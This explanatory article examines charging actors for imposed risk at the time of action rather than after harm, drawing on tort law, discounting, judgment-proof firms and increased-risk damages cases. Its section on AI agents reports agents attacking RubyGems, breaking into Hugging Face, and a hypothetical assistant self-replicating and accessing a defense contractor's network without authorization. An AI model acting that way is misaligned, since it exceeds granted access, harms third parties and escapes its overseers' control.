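# Pricing imposed risk at the time of action instead of waiting for realized harm

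## When an actor can be made to pay for a risk

Pricing imposed risk means charging a person, firm or AI system for an act that endangers others, at the time of the act or soon after, whether or not anyone is harmed. Accident law mostly relies on harm-based liability, under which an actor owes nothing until harm occurs. That may be years after the act, and a careless actor who happens to harm no one never pays. Lawyers, economists and regulators have devised several ways to collect earlier, including taxes on dangerous activities, insurance premiums, bonds, and damages for people exposed to a substance that may later make them ill. These methods differ a good deal in when the actor pays and how the amount is set, though writers often group them together.

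A harm is a loss that somebody suffers, such as an injury or a burnt house, and a risk is the chance of one. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over the possible harms. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives the example of an act with a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000, so its expected harm is 100. If the act also carried a 1 percent chance of another harm of 5,000, that would add 50. A risk charge is a sum the actor owes at the time of the act, equal to the act's estimated expected harm. With only the first harm, the actor would pay 100 every time, although no harm would follow nine times out of ten.

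### Torts and damages

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can sue the wrongdoer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* gives negligent injury, battery, deceit and defamation as prominent examples. The plaintiff (the person suing) must show that each element of the wrong is more likely than not, a lower standard than the proof beyond a reasonable doubt required in criminal cases.

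Negligence produces more litigation than any other tort. A person commits it by injuring someone through failing to take reasonable care, which courts measure by what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances, whatever the defendant's own abilities. In the leading case, a farmer was warned that his hayrick might catch fire by itself. He tried to reduce the danger but made it worse, and the fire spread to his neighbor's cottages. The court held him liable even though it accepted that he had done his best.

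Under strict liability, the actor pays for the harm an activity causes even after taking every reasonable precaution. In an example using Shavell's numbers, an act has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000, and a precaution would remove the whole expected harm of 100. On the economic account of negligence developed by the American judge Richard Posner, an actor who skips the precaution is negligent if it costs 60 but not if it costs 150. If an accident follows in the second case, the actor owes nothing under negligence but 1,000 under strict liability. Over many such acts, strict liability costs the actor an average of 100 per act, the same as the risk charge. An early charge would therefore add nothing to the incentives under strict liability if every injurer could pay, every victim could find the injurer, and nobody minded delay or uncertainty, so the economic case for charging at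 the time of the act depends on at least one of those conditions failing.

Compensatory damages make up for the victim's losses, such as repairs, hospital bills and lost wages. Punitive damages are added to these and, unlike a fine, also go to the victim. Courts outside the United States very rarely award them. Because punitive damages need not match the loss in the case, some writers on AI want to use them to charge for the risk of disasters too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report on American liability law and insurance markets, recommends expanding punitive damages to address uninsurable risk, which in the AI liability debate means the risk of harm so large that no court could collect the damages.

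### Why courts wait for an injury

The day before the hayrick burned, the neighbor faced the same danger from the careless farmer but had no claim for damages. Keith (2026) explains in *Panel: AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* that to win an American negligence claim, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty to be careful, failed to meet it, and thereby caused an injury of a kind the law recognizes. Tort law has no counterpart to criminal law's punishment of attempts. A few torts, such as trespass to land, require no damage, and a court may then award a token sum, called nominal damages, to mark the wrong. The standard of proof is a further obstacle, because a person with a 10 percent chance of falling ill cannot show that the illness is more likely than not.

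A court can sometimes step in before harm occurs by issuing an injunction, an order to stop the dangerous activity. According to The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, Florida's attorney general asked in autumn 2026 for an order temporarily blocking OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures that an outside group had approved. An injunction forbids the activity or attaches conditions to it, but it doesn't put a price on the risk that remains.

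Some philosophers think the nature of a tort requires courts to wait for injury. Ernest Weinrib treats the careless act and the resulting injury as a single event between two people, which is why the defendant owes damages to this particular plaintiff. On that view, someone who has only made the neighborhood more dangerous has not yet done anything a court could put right. Economists attach less importance to the link between defendant and plaintiff. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Posner holds that the plaintiff receives damages as an incentive to sue. In principle, then, the money could be collected earlier or sent to someone else.

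Economists' reasons for waiting for harm are practical. Shavell points out that the state often knows less than the actor about how dangerous an act is. Officials may not know how likely somebody is to step on an exposed live wire, and an accident gives them evidence. Most dangerous behavior also hurts nobody, so he guesses that courts trying to penalize all of it would face at least a thousand times as many cases as they do now. And victims who can collect damages have a reason to report what they know, which in a car accident usually includes who hit them. He admits that much of this is conjecture, but it is plausible for car accidents and falling objects, where the victim can see the injurer and the injurer usually has assets or insurance.

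Relying on damages after harm occurs is much less plausible where the injurer is hard to find or could never pay. Economists call an actor judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it owes, because its assets are too small or the firm no longer exists. Suppose the actor in Shavell's example gains 50 from an act whose expected harm is 100, so the act does more harm than good. The threat of damages deters him only if he owns at least 500, because a 10 percent chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50. A certain charge of 100 when he acts deters him if he owns as little as 50. This gap widens as the harm becomes less likely. Shavell thinks much safety regulation exists for the same reason. A fire in a movie theater or an accident at a nuclear plant can cost far more than the owner has, so the state acts before the harm. For example, it fines a hotel for operating without sprinklers even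 if no fire ever starts.

### From the act to the judgment

Suppose a plant begins leaking solvent in 2026 and people nearby start drinking it in their well water in 2028. A test detects the solvent in the wells in 2036, one of the drinkers falls ill in 2045, and a court orders the company to pay in 2049. This timeline has five points: the act, the exposure of others to risk, the discovery of that exposure, the harm, and the judgment. The order can change, since people often learn of an exposure only because somebody has fallen ill. In a car crash, everything except the judgment happens within seconds. Harm that appears long after the act that caused it is called latent harm, and the interval between the two (nineteen years here) is the latency.

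Shavell divides the timeline more coarsely, into intervention before the act, after the act, and after the harm. An earlier article, *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell 1993), sorts tort actions, safety regulation, injunctions and corrective taxes partly by the stage at which the law intervenes. Exposure and discovery are separate stages here because some remedies depend on them. For example, a resident who does not know about the solvent cannot sue over it.

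| Instrument | When payment falls due | What the sum is proportional to | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk charge | At the act | The estimated expected harm of the act | Usually the state |
| Risk-based premium | Before the activity, and again at each renewal | The insurer's estimate of the losses it will have to cover, plus its costs | The insurer, which pays for covered losses |
| Bond | Before the activity starts | Usually the size of the loss to cover, or an amount fixed by rule | A public body or other holder, which releases it if no covered loss occurs |
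| Increased-risk damages | After the exposure and its discovery, before any injury appears | The added probability of injury, multiplied by its size | The exposed person |
| Medical monitoring | After the exposure and its discovery, usually before any illness | The cost of the tests | The exposed person, or a fund that pays for the tests |
| Loss of chance | Usually after the bad outcome | The lost probability of a good outcome, multiplied by its value | The patient or the patient's family |
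| Compensatory damages | After the harm, at judgment or settlement | The loss that occurred | The injured person |
| Punitive damages | Together with compensatory damages | The gravity of the conduct, with no fixed formula | The injured person |

Liability for risk does not always combine early payment with a price based on probability. Under the loss-of-chance doctrine, a doctor whose mistake deprived a patient of a 30 percent chance of recovery may have to pay in proportion to that chance, but usually only after the patient has failed to recover. In medical monitoring cases, the defendant pays before the illness, but the amount depends on the cost of the tests, so two people whose risks differ fivefold may be owed the same amount because they need the same yearly scan.

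A bond, like a risk charge, requires the actor to find money at the start. But an actor that causes no covered loss gets the money back, so it pays only the cost of tying the money up, or a guarantor's fee. An insurance premium is closer to a risk charge, provided that the insurer can tell careful clients from careless ones. Increased-risk damages (which economists call a tort for risk) equal expected harm, much as a risk charge does, but someone must first discover the exposure and sue. The damages go to the person put in danger, whereas a state that collects a risk charge may have no duty to pass any of it on.

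An actor could also be charged twice for the same risk. If the actor in Shavell's example pays 100 when acting and is still liable for the full 1,000 if the harm occurs, the act costs 200 on average, double its expected harm. A legislature that adds an early charge to ordinary liability has to credit one payment against the other, or it will discourage some acts that are worth their risk.

### Why AI agents raise the question

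An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or software with limited human direction. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites a definition under which an agent may take several consequential actions before a human intervenes. Agents also multiply quickly. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents launched on January 28, 2026, registered more than 770,000 of them within days, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center says one task can pass through thousands of subagents, until no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

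People may learn only later what an agent did. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of packages led the software registry RubyGems to pause new sign-ups. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, recounts that independent researchers only later tied the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents. OpenAI has said that it is investigating. Slow attribution delayed any claim even though the disruption was immediate, whereas with a cancer that takes nineteen years to appear, the delay comes from the harm itself.

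By the time harm is discovered, the agent that caused it may be gone. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household whose AI assistant, with the owner's approval, tries to improve the internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network without authorization. Some of the agents that probed the router no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that authorized the connection. A surviving agent would not be worth suing either, because tort law treats AI systems as objects incapable of legal responsibility (*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, 2025) and an agent ordinarily owns nothing.

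The agent's lack of money matters less than it first seems, because plaintiffs will sue the company behind it. "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company," Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said at an October 2026 panel that Keith reported on. OpenAI, whose agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, was both identifiable and rich. Recovering damages is harder when the deployer (the person or company that puts a model to work, as distinct from the developer that builds it) is small, abroad or unknown. Arbel and colleagues add that anyone who might be liable has a reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace. Contracts can also shift liability to people less able to pay. Dickinson Wright describes one large provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

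The applicable liability rule is unsettled. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes law professor Ryan Calo's view that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence while norms of reasonable care are still forming. Donald Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger from agents. The remaining risk would fall on the victims, as it does when the actor reasonably skips the precaution costing 150. A risk charge would still make the actor pay for that risk.

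However, charging for a risk at the time of the act requires someone to estimate the danger in advance, and outsiders may be badly placed to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that full information about companies' risk management is not public and that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices. On Shavell's reasoning, the developer's better knowledge is a reason to wait for the evidence that comes with actual harm, while untraceable agents and actors who can't pay are reasons to charge sooner. Waiting probably makes more sense for a large developer that knows its own system well than for an anonymous deployer whom nobody will find afterwards, but only up to the point where the harm exceeds what even the large developer could pay.

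## How delay weakens a penalty

Damages that a court may award years from now influence an actor only through what they are worth to it on the day it acts. A formula for that value is:

V = p × q × s × min(D, A) / (1 + r)^t

Here p is the probability that the act causes harm, q is the probability that a court then holds the actor liable, and s is the probability that the actor still exists and is solvent when it has to pay. D is the damages, and A is the assets the actor will have by then. The actor pays min(D, A), the smaller of the two, because it can't pay more than it has. The discount rate, r, is how much less a cost counts in a present decision for each year it is delayed, and t is the number of years from the act to the payment.

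Suppose an act has a 1 percent chance of causing 10 million dollars of harm in ten years, and a precaution costing 50,000 dollars would remove the risk. The expected harm is 100,000 dollars. If society discounts at 3 percent a year, that is worth 74,409 dollars today, so the precaution is worth taking. But even if a court were certain to award the full 10 million as soon as the harm occurred, an actor that discounts at 12 percent would value the expected penalty at only 32,197 dollars. If the actor also expects only a 70 percent chance of being solvent in ten years, the penalty's present value to it drops to 22,538 dollars. This is less than half the cost of the precaution, so the actor doesn't take it.

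### Society discounts too

A delay before the harm weakens deterrence only if the actor discounts the future more heavily than society does or might never pay. In this example, the harm is ten years away, as is the payment, and society also counts distant losses for less, partly because money it doesn't spend on a precaution today can earn a return in the meantime. An actor that discounted at society's rate of 3 percent and was certain to pay would value the threat at 74,409 dollars, the same as the present value of the harm to society, and would take the precaution. If the harm were thirty years away, its present value would be 41,199 dollars, and society would do better not to spend 50,000 dollars on the precaution.

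The gap matters little over a year and a great deal over decades, as the same expected harm of 100,000 dollars shows at different delays:

| Years until the harm | Value to society at 3% | Value to the actor at 12% | Actor's value as a share of society's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $97,087 | $89,286 | 92% |
| 10 | $74,409 | $32,197 | 43% |
| 20 | $55,368 | $10,367 | 19% |
| 30 | $41,199 | $3,338 | 8% |

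Economists who study prison sentences face the same comparison. *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1999) includes both the offender's discounting of future years in prison and the discounting of their cost to the public.

Society's discount rate justifies discounting the penalty only for the time before the harm. If a court orders payment four years after the harm and adds no interest, the actor keeps the money during those years even though the victim has already suffered the loss. In the example, even an actor that discounts at 3 percent would then value the threatened penalty at 66,112 dollars instead of 74,409. Interest at 3 percent from the date of the harm would close that gap, but not the much larger one for an actor that discounts at 12 percent.

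The social discount rate is open to dispute, especially when the harm is illness or death. Someone who thinks a death in thirty years matters as much as a death today would use a rate of zero. The expected harm would then stay at 100,000 dollars no matter how long it took to appear, and all of the actor's discounting would count as lost deterrence.

### Ways of never paying

The example assumed that a court would be certain to hold the actor liable. With a 60 percent chance, the threat would be worth 13,523 dollars instead of 22,538. A long delay before harm appears lowers this chance because witnesses die, companies throw away records, and the cause of the harm becomes harder to establish. *Coping with insidious injuries* (Calhoun and Hiller, 1988) describes the problem in litigation over asbestos, a building material whose fibers cause lung disease. Only some of the people exposed to such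 a hazard fall ill, often with diseases that have other causes too, so each victim has trouble proving the cause. Victims may also live far apart and not know about one another.

Legal deadlines can end a claim even when the evidence survives. A limitation period sets a deadline for suing. In latent disease cases, many American states start that period only when the victim discovers the illness or should have discovered it. A statute of repose sets a deadline that runs from the defendant's act or the sale of a product, even if no one has been hurt yet. If a ten-year statute of repose applied to the plant whose solvent began leaking in 2026, the neighbors would lose their right to sue in 2036, nine years before the first of them fell ill.

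The defendant may also be gone by the time people fall ill. A company can sell its business, pay the proceeds to shareholders and dissolve, which may leave victims with nobody to sue. Bankruptcy can limit what victims collect even from a company that still operates. Johns-Manville, an American asbestos manufacturer, sought bankruptcy protection from its victims' claims while still solvent and profitable. Calhoun and Hiller conclude that such powerful companies can postpone liability and sometimes escape it, although they are also the defendants most able to compensate victims. Insurance doesn't reliably cover the shortfall. *Compensation for Occupational Disease* describes reserves too small to pay the asbestos claimants, and argues that long latency makes it harder for insurers to spread the risk.

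The chance that a firm will close before it is penalized works much like a higher discount rate. A firm with a 3.5 percent chance of failing each year has about a 70 percent chance of lasting ten years. If it discounts future penalties at 12 percent a year, the added risk of failure has the same effect as raising that rate to about 16 percent. Founders who think their start-up has an even chance of closing within five years will therefore give little weight to a judgment in year fifteen, however patient they are.

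Managers may leave long before their company fails. A manager with a 15 percent chance of leaving each year has about a 20 percent chance of still being there after ten years, while the savings from skipping a precaution appear in this year's results. Shareholders could partly correct this incentive by paying part of the manager's bonus much later, but they would do so only if they cared about the liability themselves.

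Shareholders may have little reason to object when a company pollutes now and faces penalties much later. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) studies DuPont, a chemical company that emitted the toxic chemical PFOA for six decades. It uses internal documents from later trials to compare the cost of curbing the emissions with the eventual legal bills. An earlier summary of the research, *Is Pollution Value Maximizing?* (2017), reports that even managers who foresaw every later liability would have served shareholders better by polluting, as long as they put the chance of getting caught below 19 percent. The threshold is this high because the liabilities, discounted to the time of the decision, were only about five times the cost of prevention.

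Nobody can check what probability DuPont's managers had in mind. According to the summary, a low one was reasonable because DuPont was exposed only through an unlikely series of events, and other users of the chemical, such as 3M, had escaped such heavy liability as of 2017. A later version of *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* treats the long lag between emitting the chemical and paying for it as the main reason litigation failed to deter. DuPont was large and respected, so a late penalty can fail even against a defendant with plenty of money.

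### Raising the damages

If the actor counts only part of the harm, a court could multiply the damages to make up the difference, but this works only until the damages equal the actor's assets. In the worked example, society values the expected harm at 74,409 dollars and the actor values the threat of damages at 22,538, so damages of about 3.3 times the loss, or 33 million dollars, would fully correct the incentive if the actor could pay them. Suppose the actor will have only 15 million dollars, one and a half times the loss. Given a 1 percent chance of causing the harm and a 70 percent chance of still existing when damages are due, its expected loss is worth at most 33,807 dollars today. The actor still declines the precaution, and it would do the same if the court threatened damages of a billion.

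There is reason to treat an actor that nobody catches separately from one that cannot pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, note that earlier writers used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof injurer" as synonyms, and propose to distinguish them. If courts hold only half of all injurers liable, doubling the damages restores deterrence against a rich injurer but does nothing against one whose assets the ordinary damages would already exhaust. Holding the other half liable too would restore deterrence against both kinds of injurer.

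Certainty may matter more than severity for prison sentences too. Mungan and Klick consider criminals who value the money from a crime less the longer they must wait to enjoy it. A higher chance of prison makes that wait more likely, while a longer sentence only adds years after the money has already lost much of its value to them.

Listokin (2007), in *Crime and (with a lag) punishment*, proposes that criminal courts adjust each penalty for its delay, much as civil courts can add interest for the time before judgment. If an offender can borrow at 10 percent, a fine of 10 dollars today is as severe as one of 11 dollars in a year. At that rate, a fine imposed in 2049 for the solvent leak of 2026 would have to be nine times as large as one imposed immediately. Listokin mainly wants offenders who committed the same crime to receive equally severe sentences. He would therefore shorten sentences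 that come quickly and lengthen those that come late, and he expects the average to stay about the same. His proposal is theoretical, and it requires courts to know how steeply offenders discount future penalties.

### When the discount rate changes with the delay

Interest of this kind works if the offender discounts exponentially, as the formula above assumes. Each extra year of delay then removes the same fraction of the penalty's remaining weight, so a surcharge that grows by a fixed percentage each year can offset the delay, whether it lasts one year or thirty.

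Psychologists can often describe people's choices better with hyperbolic discounting than with a constant yearly discount rate. Under hyperbolic discounting, a penalty of size F after t years is worth F / (1 + kt) today, and a larger k means more impatience. The value drops steeply at first and slowly later. With k at 0.5, a penalty keeps two thirds of its weight after one year, one sixth after ten and one sixteenth after thirty. To restore its full weight, a court would have to multiply the penalty by 1.5 after one year and by 6 after ten. A surcharge compounding at 50 percent a year would be right after one year, but after ten it would multiply the penalty by almost 58.

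Even if a court could draw up a table with a separate multiplier for each delay, the table would fail, because someone who discounts hyperbolically can change their mind about the same penalty as time passes. For example, suppose an engineer with k at 1 must decide whether to carry out a safety check one year from now. The check costs 50, and skipping it brings an expected penalty of 90 a year after that. Today he discounts the cost of the check to 25 and the penalty to 30, so he plans to do the check. When the date arrives, the check costs the full 50 but he discounts the penalty to only 45, so he skips it. A penalty above 75 was enough to make him plan the check, but it would have to exceed 100 to make him do it on the day.

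An exponential discounter never switches like this, because the extra year reduces the penalty by the same fraction whenever he considers it. With a hyperbolic discounter, a legislature has to decide whether to design the penalty for the person as he plans or as he acts. *Which Self Should the Law Target?*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, makes a related point about criminal punishment, arguing that legislators must choose among a person's different "selves" when they design a penalty. A charge of 90 due on the same day as the check would avoid the problem, because 90 outweighs 50 however far off that day is.

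People also differ in how impatient they are, and their impatience can change. *Value preference in forensic population* (Sebalo, Darashkevich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies of people who had committed offenses. In one experiment with 40 male prisoners, watching somebody choose larger, later rewards made the prisoners choose them more often for up to a month. A multiplier based on somebody's impatience in one month could therefore be wrong the next.

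### Evidence from crime

Most evidence on how people respond to late penalties comes from research on crime. Economists have long suspected that impatient people are more willing to break the law, because the proceeds come at once and the punishment comes later. In 1988, Michael Davis built a model in which people's attitudes toward the future explain why some are more willing than others to commit crimes.

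Åkerlund, Golsteyn and colleagues (2014), in *Time Preferences and Criminal Behavior*, tested the idea on children born in the Stockholm area in 1953. In 1966 their schools asked them whether they would rather have a sum of money now, worth about 900 kronor today, or ten times as much in five years. The researchers matched the answers of 6,749 boys with their criminal records up to the age of 31. About 29 percent had a conviction. Boys who had said they would certainly wait were 9.3 percentage points less likely to have one than boys who had said they would certainly take the money now, a difference equal to 32 percent of the average rate. The findings appeared in a journal in 2016 as *Time discounting and criminal behavior*.

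Preferring the 900 kronor implies a discount rate of at least 58 percent a year. At that rate, the expected harm of 100,000 dollars in the worked example would be worth only about 1,000 dollars today. But only 13 percent of the children chose the smaller sum, and only about half of these were certain. The boys who were certain also had a distinctly different conviction rate from the others. Rates differed little among the rest, so moderate impatience may not matter much for crime.

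After accounting for the parents' education and income and the boys' scores on a cognitive test, the researchers found a link between impatience and crime about a third as strong as the one between intelligence and crime. The link shrank by around 40 percent when they also accounted for how long the boys stayed in school, so impatience may lead to crime partly through less schooling. Impatience was better at predicting whether a boy would ever have a conviction than how many he would have. The money was imaginary, though, and impatient boys may have differed from patient ones in ways the researchers could not measure.

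In *Crime, Punishment, and Myopia*, Lee and McCrary (2005) studied young offenders in Florida around their eighteenth birthday, when the law begins to treat them as adults and sentences get longer. Offenders who cared about the distant future should have cut back on crime as soon as they turned eighteen. The drop was small, and Lee and McCrary conclude that potential offenders are "extremely impatient, myopic, or both." But some offenders may not have known how much sentences changed at eighteen, or may not have expected to be caught, and either could also explain a small drop.

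Other results are mixed. A review by Sebalo and colleagues found that impatience is associated with crime in general but only weakly with violence. Most of the studies measured people at a single point in time, but two followed them for longer. One found that impatience predicted the number of convictions among 411 British men, while the other found no significant link with property or violent crime among 215 Dutch men on parole who had substance use disorders.

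Distant penalties probably have little effect on some people, but the evidence doesn't show how much a given delay weakens deterrence. Åkerlund and colleagues measured impatience, and Lee and McCrary measured the response to longer sentences, but neither study compared the same penalty at two delays. A company that plans its investments decades ahead might respond quite differently from a teenage burglar, and an AI agent might respond differently from both.

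### The judgment-proof problem

Limited assets can draw an actor into activities it should avoid, and they also weaken its reason to be careful, even if it is perfectly patient and certain to be held liable. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzes an injurer who owns $30,000 and may cause $100,000 of harm. In his model, x is the cost of care and p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care increases. The socially best level of care minimizes x + p(x) × 100,000, but under strict liability a risk-neutral injurer minimizes x + p(x) × 30,000. He therefore takes too little care, and an injurer with very low assets takes none.

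Negligence deters such actors somewhat better than strict liability, because they owe nothing if they take proper care. Suppose a precaution costs 2,000 dollars in effort and cuts the chance of the 100,000-dollar accident from 10 percent to 5 percent. The injurer ought to take it, because it reduces expected harm by 5,000 dollars. Under strict liability, it reduces his own expected loss by only 1,500 dollars, which is 5 percent of his 30,000 dollars in assets, so he skips it. Under negligence, he takes it, because it removes a 10 percent chance of losing 30,000 dollars, an expected loss of 3,000 dollars. If his assets were below 20,000 dollars, that expected loss would be less than the cost of the precaution, and he would skip it even under negligence.

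People with few assets also have less reason to insure voluntarily. If the injurer with 30,000 dollars bought full cover for the 100,000-dollar accident, seven tenths of his premium would pay for losses he could never have paid himself. Shavell shows that someone indifferent to risk would buy no cover in this position, while someone who dislikes risk would buy it only if his assets were large enough.

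A company can also choose to have few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argue that long latency gives companies both a motive and an opportunity to do so. Damages may be enormous by the time workers fall ill, and the company has years before then to put its assets out of their reach. It can, for example, divest the stage of production that exposes workers to the hazard and leave it to a small separate company. Workers who later sue can then reach only the small company's assets.

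To test whether companies separate off dangerous work to avoid liability, Ringleb and Wiggins ran a regression on the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980. Changes to liability rules in the early 1970s had given companies more reason to do this. They report that these changes coincided with substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors, which they take as a sign that divestiture may be a serious problem. The evidence is indirect, because small firms may enter an industry for other reasons, such as cheaper specialist suppliers, and a count of entrants doesn't show which were set up to avoid liability. But the tactic would suit any business with a distant and possibly ruinous liability, including one that could deploy its AI agents through a subsidiary with almost no assets.

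Courts can respond by making the parent company pay for harm its subsidiary caused. Shavell expects this to reduce risk where the parent has assets of its own and can control the subsidiary. Another option is to let only companies with substantial assets carry out a dangerous activity, but he objects that this excludes some who should be allowed to take part. A chemical plant might be capable of causing several million dollars of harm but have an expected harm of only $100,000, because accidents are rare. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who couldn't pay for an accident but would willingly pay $100,000 for the risk. A risk charge of that amount would let them operate the plant.

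## Damages for increased risk before any injury appears

People a company has put in danger could sue for increased-risk damages at once instead of waiting to fall ill. Suppose the test in 2036 shows that the solvent in the wells has raised one drinker's chance of a liver disease from 5 to 15 percent, and that the disease would cost her 500,000 dollars. She would claim 50,000 dollars, which is the 10-percentage-point increase in risk multiplied by that loss. If the illness would not appear until 2045, a careful court would discount the award for those nine years, which at 3 percent a year leaves 38,321 dollars.

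An award in 2036 would come ten years after the leak began and thirteen years before the judgment she might otherwise win in 2049. In 2026, a company that discounts at 12 percent and is sure to stay solvent values the early award at 12,338 dollars and the later judgment, an expected 50,000 dollars, at only 3,689. At society's rate of 3 percent, the expected harm is worth 28,514 dollars in 2026. Suing early therefore more than triples the company's liability as valued in 2026, but leaves it below half the value of the expected harm, because nobody can sue until somebody tests the water.

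### What American courts require

Most American courts would dismiss her claim, because they compensate a plaintiff for a future illness only if she shows that it is more likely than not to occur. The New Jersey Supreme Court reviewed the case law in *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987). In one of the cases, a federal appeals court said that a barge worker drenched with a cancer-causing chemical could recover for his added risk only if the exposure would "more probably than not" lead to cancer. Several other courts also required some present sign of disease. An asbestos plaintiff who had such a sign and a greater than fifty percent chance of cancer could recover for the cancer before he had it.

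Liability jumps at the threshold. A factory that gives each of 1,000 neighbors an extra 10 percent chance of a disease will make about 100 of them ill, but it owes them nothing before they fall ill. A factory that gives ten neighbors a 60 percent chance could face claims from all ten immediately, although it will cause only about six illnesses. Pollution usually spreads a small added risk over many people, so the threshold excludes most of the claims for which increased-risk damages would be useful.

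*Ayers* involved 339 residents whose wells were contaminated by chemicals from the township's landfill. In November 1978 the local health board told them not to drink the water, and for nearly two years they had no running water at home. A jury found the township's conduct "palpably unreasonable" and awarded them about 15.9 million dollars, the largest part of it for regular medical tests. The trial judge did not let the jury consider the residents' increased risk of disease. A toxicologist had testified that four of the twelve chemicals were known to cause cancer and that the residents' risk had risen, but he could not say by how much because scientists knew too little about how the chemicals interact.

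On appeal, the state's highest court accepted that a raised risk of disease from significant exposure is an "injury" under the statute governing claims against public bodies, but it refused to compensate a risk that nobody had quantified. The majority feared vast numbers of lawsuits over diseases that might never appear, in which juries would have to guess at the amounts. It also thought judges should be slow to accept new kinds of claims against public bodies. A dissenting judge pointed out that juries already put a value on emotional distress and harm to reputation. The majority answered that those harms, unlike a future disease, have happened by the time of trial.

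The majority acknowledged that, under its decision, residents who developed cancer decades later might be unable to prove that the water had caused it, and so might never collect anything. It also acknowledged that legal scholars overwhelmingly favored compensating people for a significantly increased risk. It left open whether a claim could succeed if a disease was reasonably probable.

The New Jersey Supreme Court heard a similar claim against private companies in *Mauro v. Raymark Industries* (1989). An expert testified to a "high probability" that the plaintiff, whom asbestos had already injured, had an increased risk of cancer. But the expert could not say that the plaintiff would probably get cancer, so the court again refused damages for the risk. Under this rule, a person whose risk rises from 5 to 10 percent cannot recover damages for the increase, even if a scientist is quite certain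 that the exposure caused it.

### One lawsuit or two

A plaintiff normally has to bring every claim arising from the same wrong in a single lawsuit. Under a strict version of this rule against claim splitting, a resident who sued over the loss of her water could not sue again if she developed cancer twenty years later. She would therefore have a strong argument for increased-risk damages in the first lawsuit, since it would be her only chance to collect anything for the cancer.

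Courts have largely removed that argument with the two-disease exception, which lets someone who has already sued over an exposure, or over one illness it caused, sue again when a different disease appears. In *Ayers*, the judges assured the residents that neither their first lawsuit nor the limitation period would block a timely claim of this kind. A claim for cancer would not exist until the disease did, so the residents could not have included it in the first suit, and the limitation period would not start before then.

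The exception protects the right to sue but does not preserve the evidence or the defendant's assets. A township will probably still exist in twenty years and can raise taxes to pay a judgment, but a waste-disposal company may be gone.

### Pleural plaques in Britain

English law has no general remedy for increased risk either. In *Rothwell v Chemical and Insulating Co Ltd and another* (2007), workers whose employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos had developed pleural plaques, areas of thickened membrane around the lungs. Plaques almost never cause symptoms and do not turn into other diseases, but they show that asbestos fibers are present, and the fibers may independently cause a fatal illness. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously rejected the workers' claims.

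In the UK Supreme Court's *Dryden and others v Johnson Matthey Plc* (2018), Lady Black explains the reasoning in *Rothwell*. Lord Hoffmann defined damage as being "worse off, physically or economically", and the plaques left nobody appreciably worse off. The workers could not make the plaques count as damage by adding the risk of cancer, because the fibers created that risk and the plaques contributed nothing to it. They could not rely on their anxiety either. One of them had developed clinical depression, which can count as damage, but he lost because his employer could not have foreseen that a person of reasonable fortitude would react that way.

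*Dryden* concerned factory workers who had become sensitive to platinum salts after their employer failed to clean its factories properly. They had no symptoms and would develop none if they stayed away from the salts. But further exposure would probably give them an allergy, so the company moved one of them to another job and dismissed the other two. The lower courts held that they had suffered no injury, but the Supreme Court unanimously allowed their appeal, as the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2018) reports. A chance of falling ill later would not have been enough, but unlike in *Rothwell*, the change in the workers' bodies already prevented them from doing jobs they could otherwise have done.

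Legislators can override such a decision. The *Damages (Asbestos-related Conditions) Act (Northern Ireland) 2011* made symptomless pleural plaques grounds for a negligence claim again. However, it based liability on the plaques rather than on the risk of cancer. Two workers who had breathed the same amount of asbestos and faced the same risk could have different rights because only one of them developed plaques.

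### Standing in federal court

Plaintiffs in American federal courts must also show "standing", because Article III of the Constitution limits those courts to real disputes. Standing requires a concrete injury that the defendant probably caused and that the court can remedy. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this requirement to a suit against a credit agency. TransUnion had marked the files of 8,185 consumers as possible matches to names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, and had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses. A jury awarded the whole group more than $60 million.

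By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that the other 6,332 people had no standing to claim damages for their inaccurate files. It compared an alert that nobody outside the company had seen to a defamatory letter left in its author's desk drawer. The risk that TransUnion might later send out the alert was not enough for damages either, although a person who faces a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk may ask for an injunction. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) explains that part of the reasoning was that, in a suit about the past, a court can see in hindsight whether the risk led to harm.

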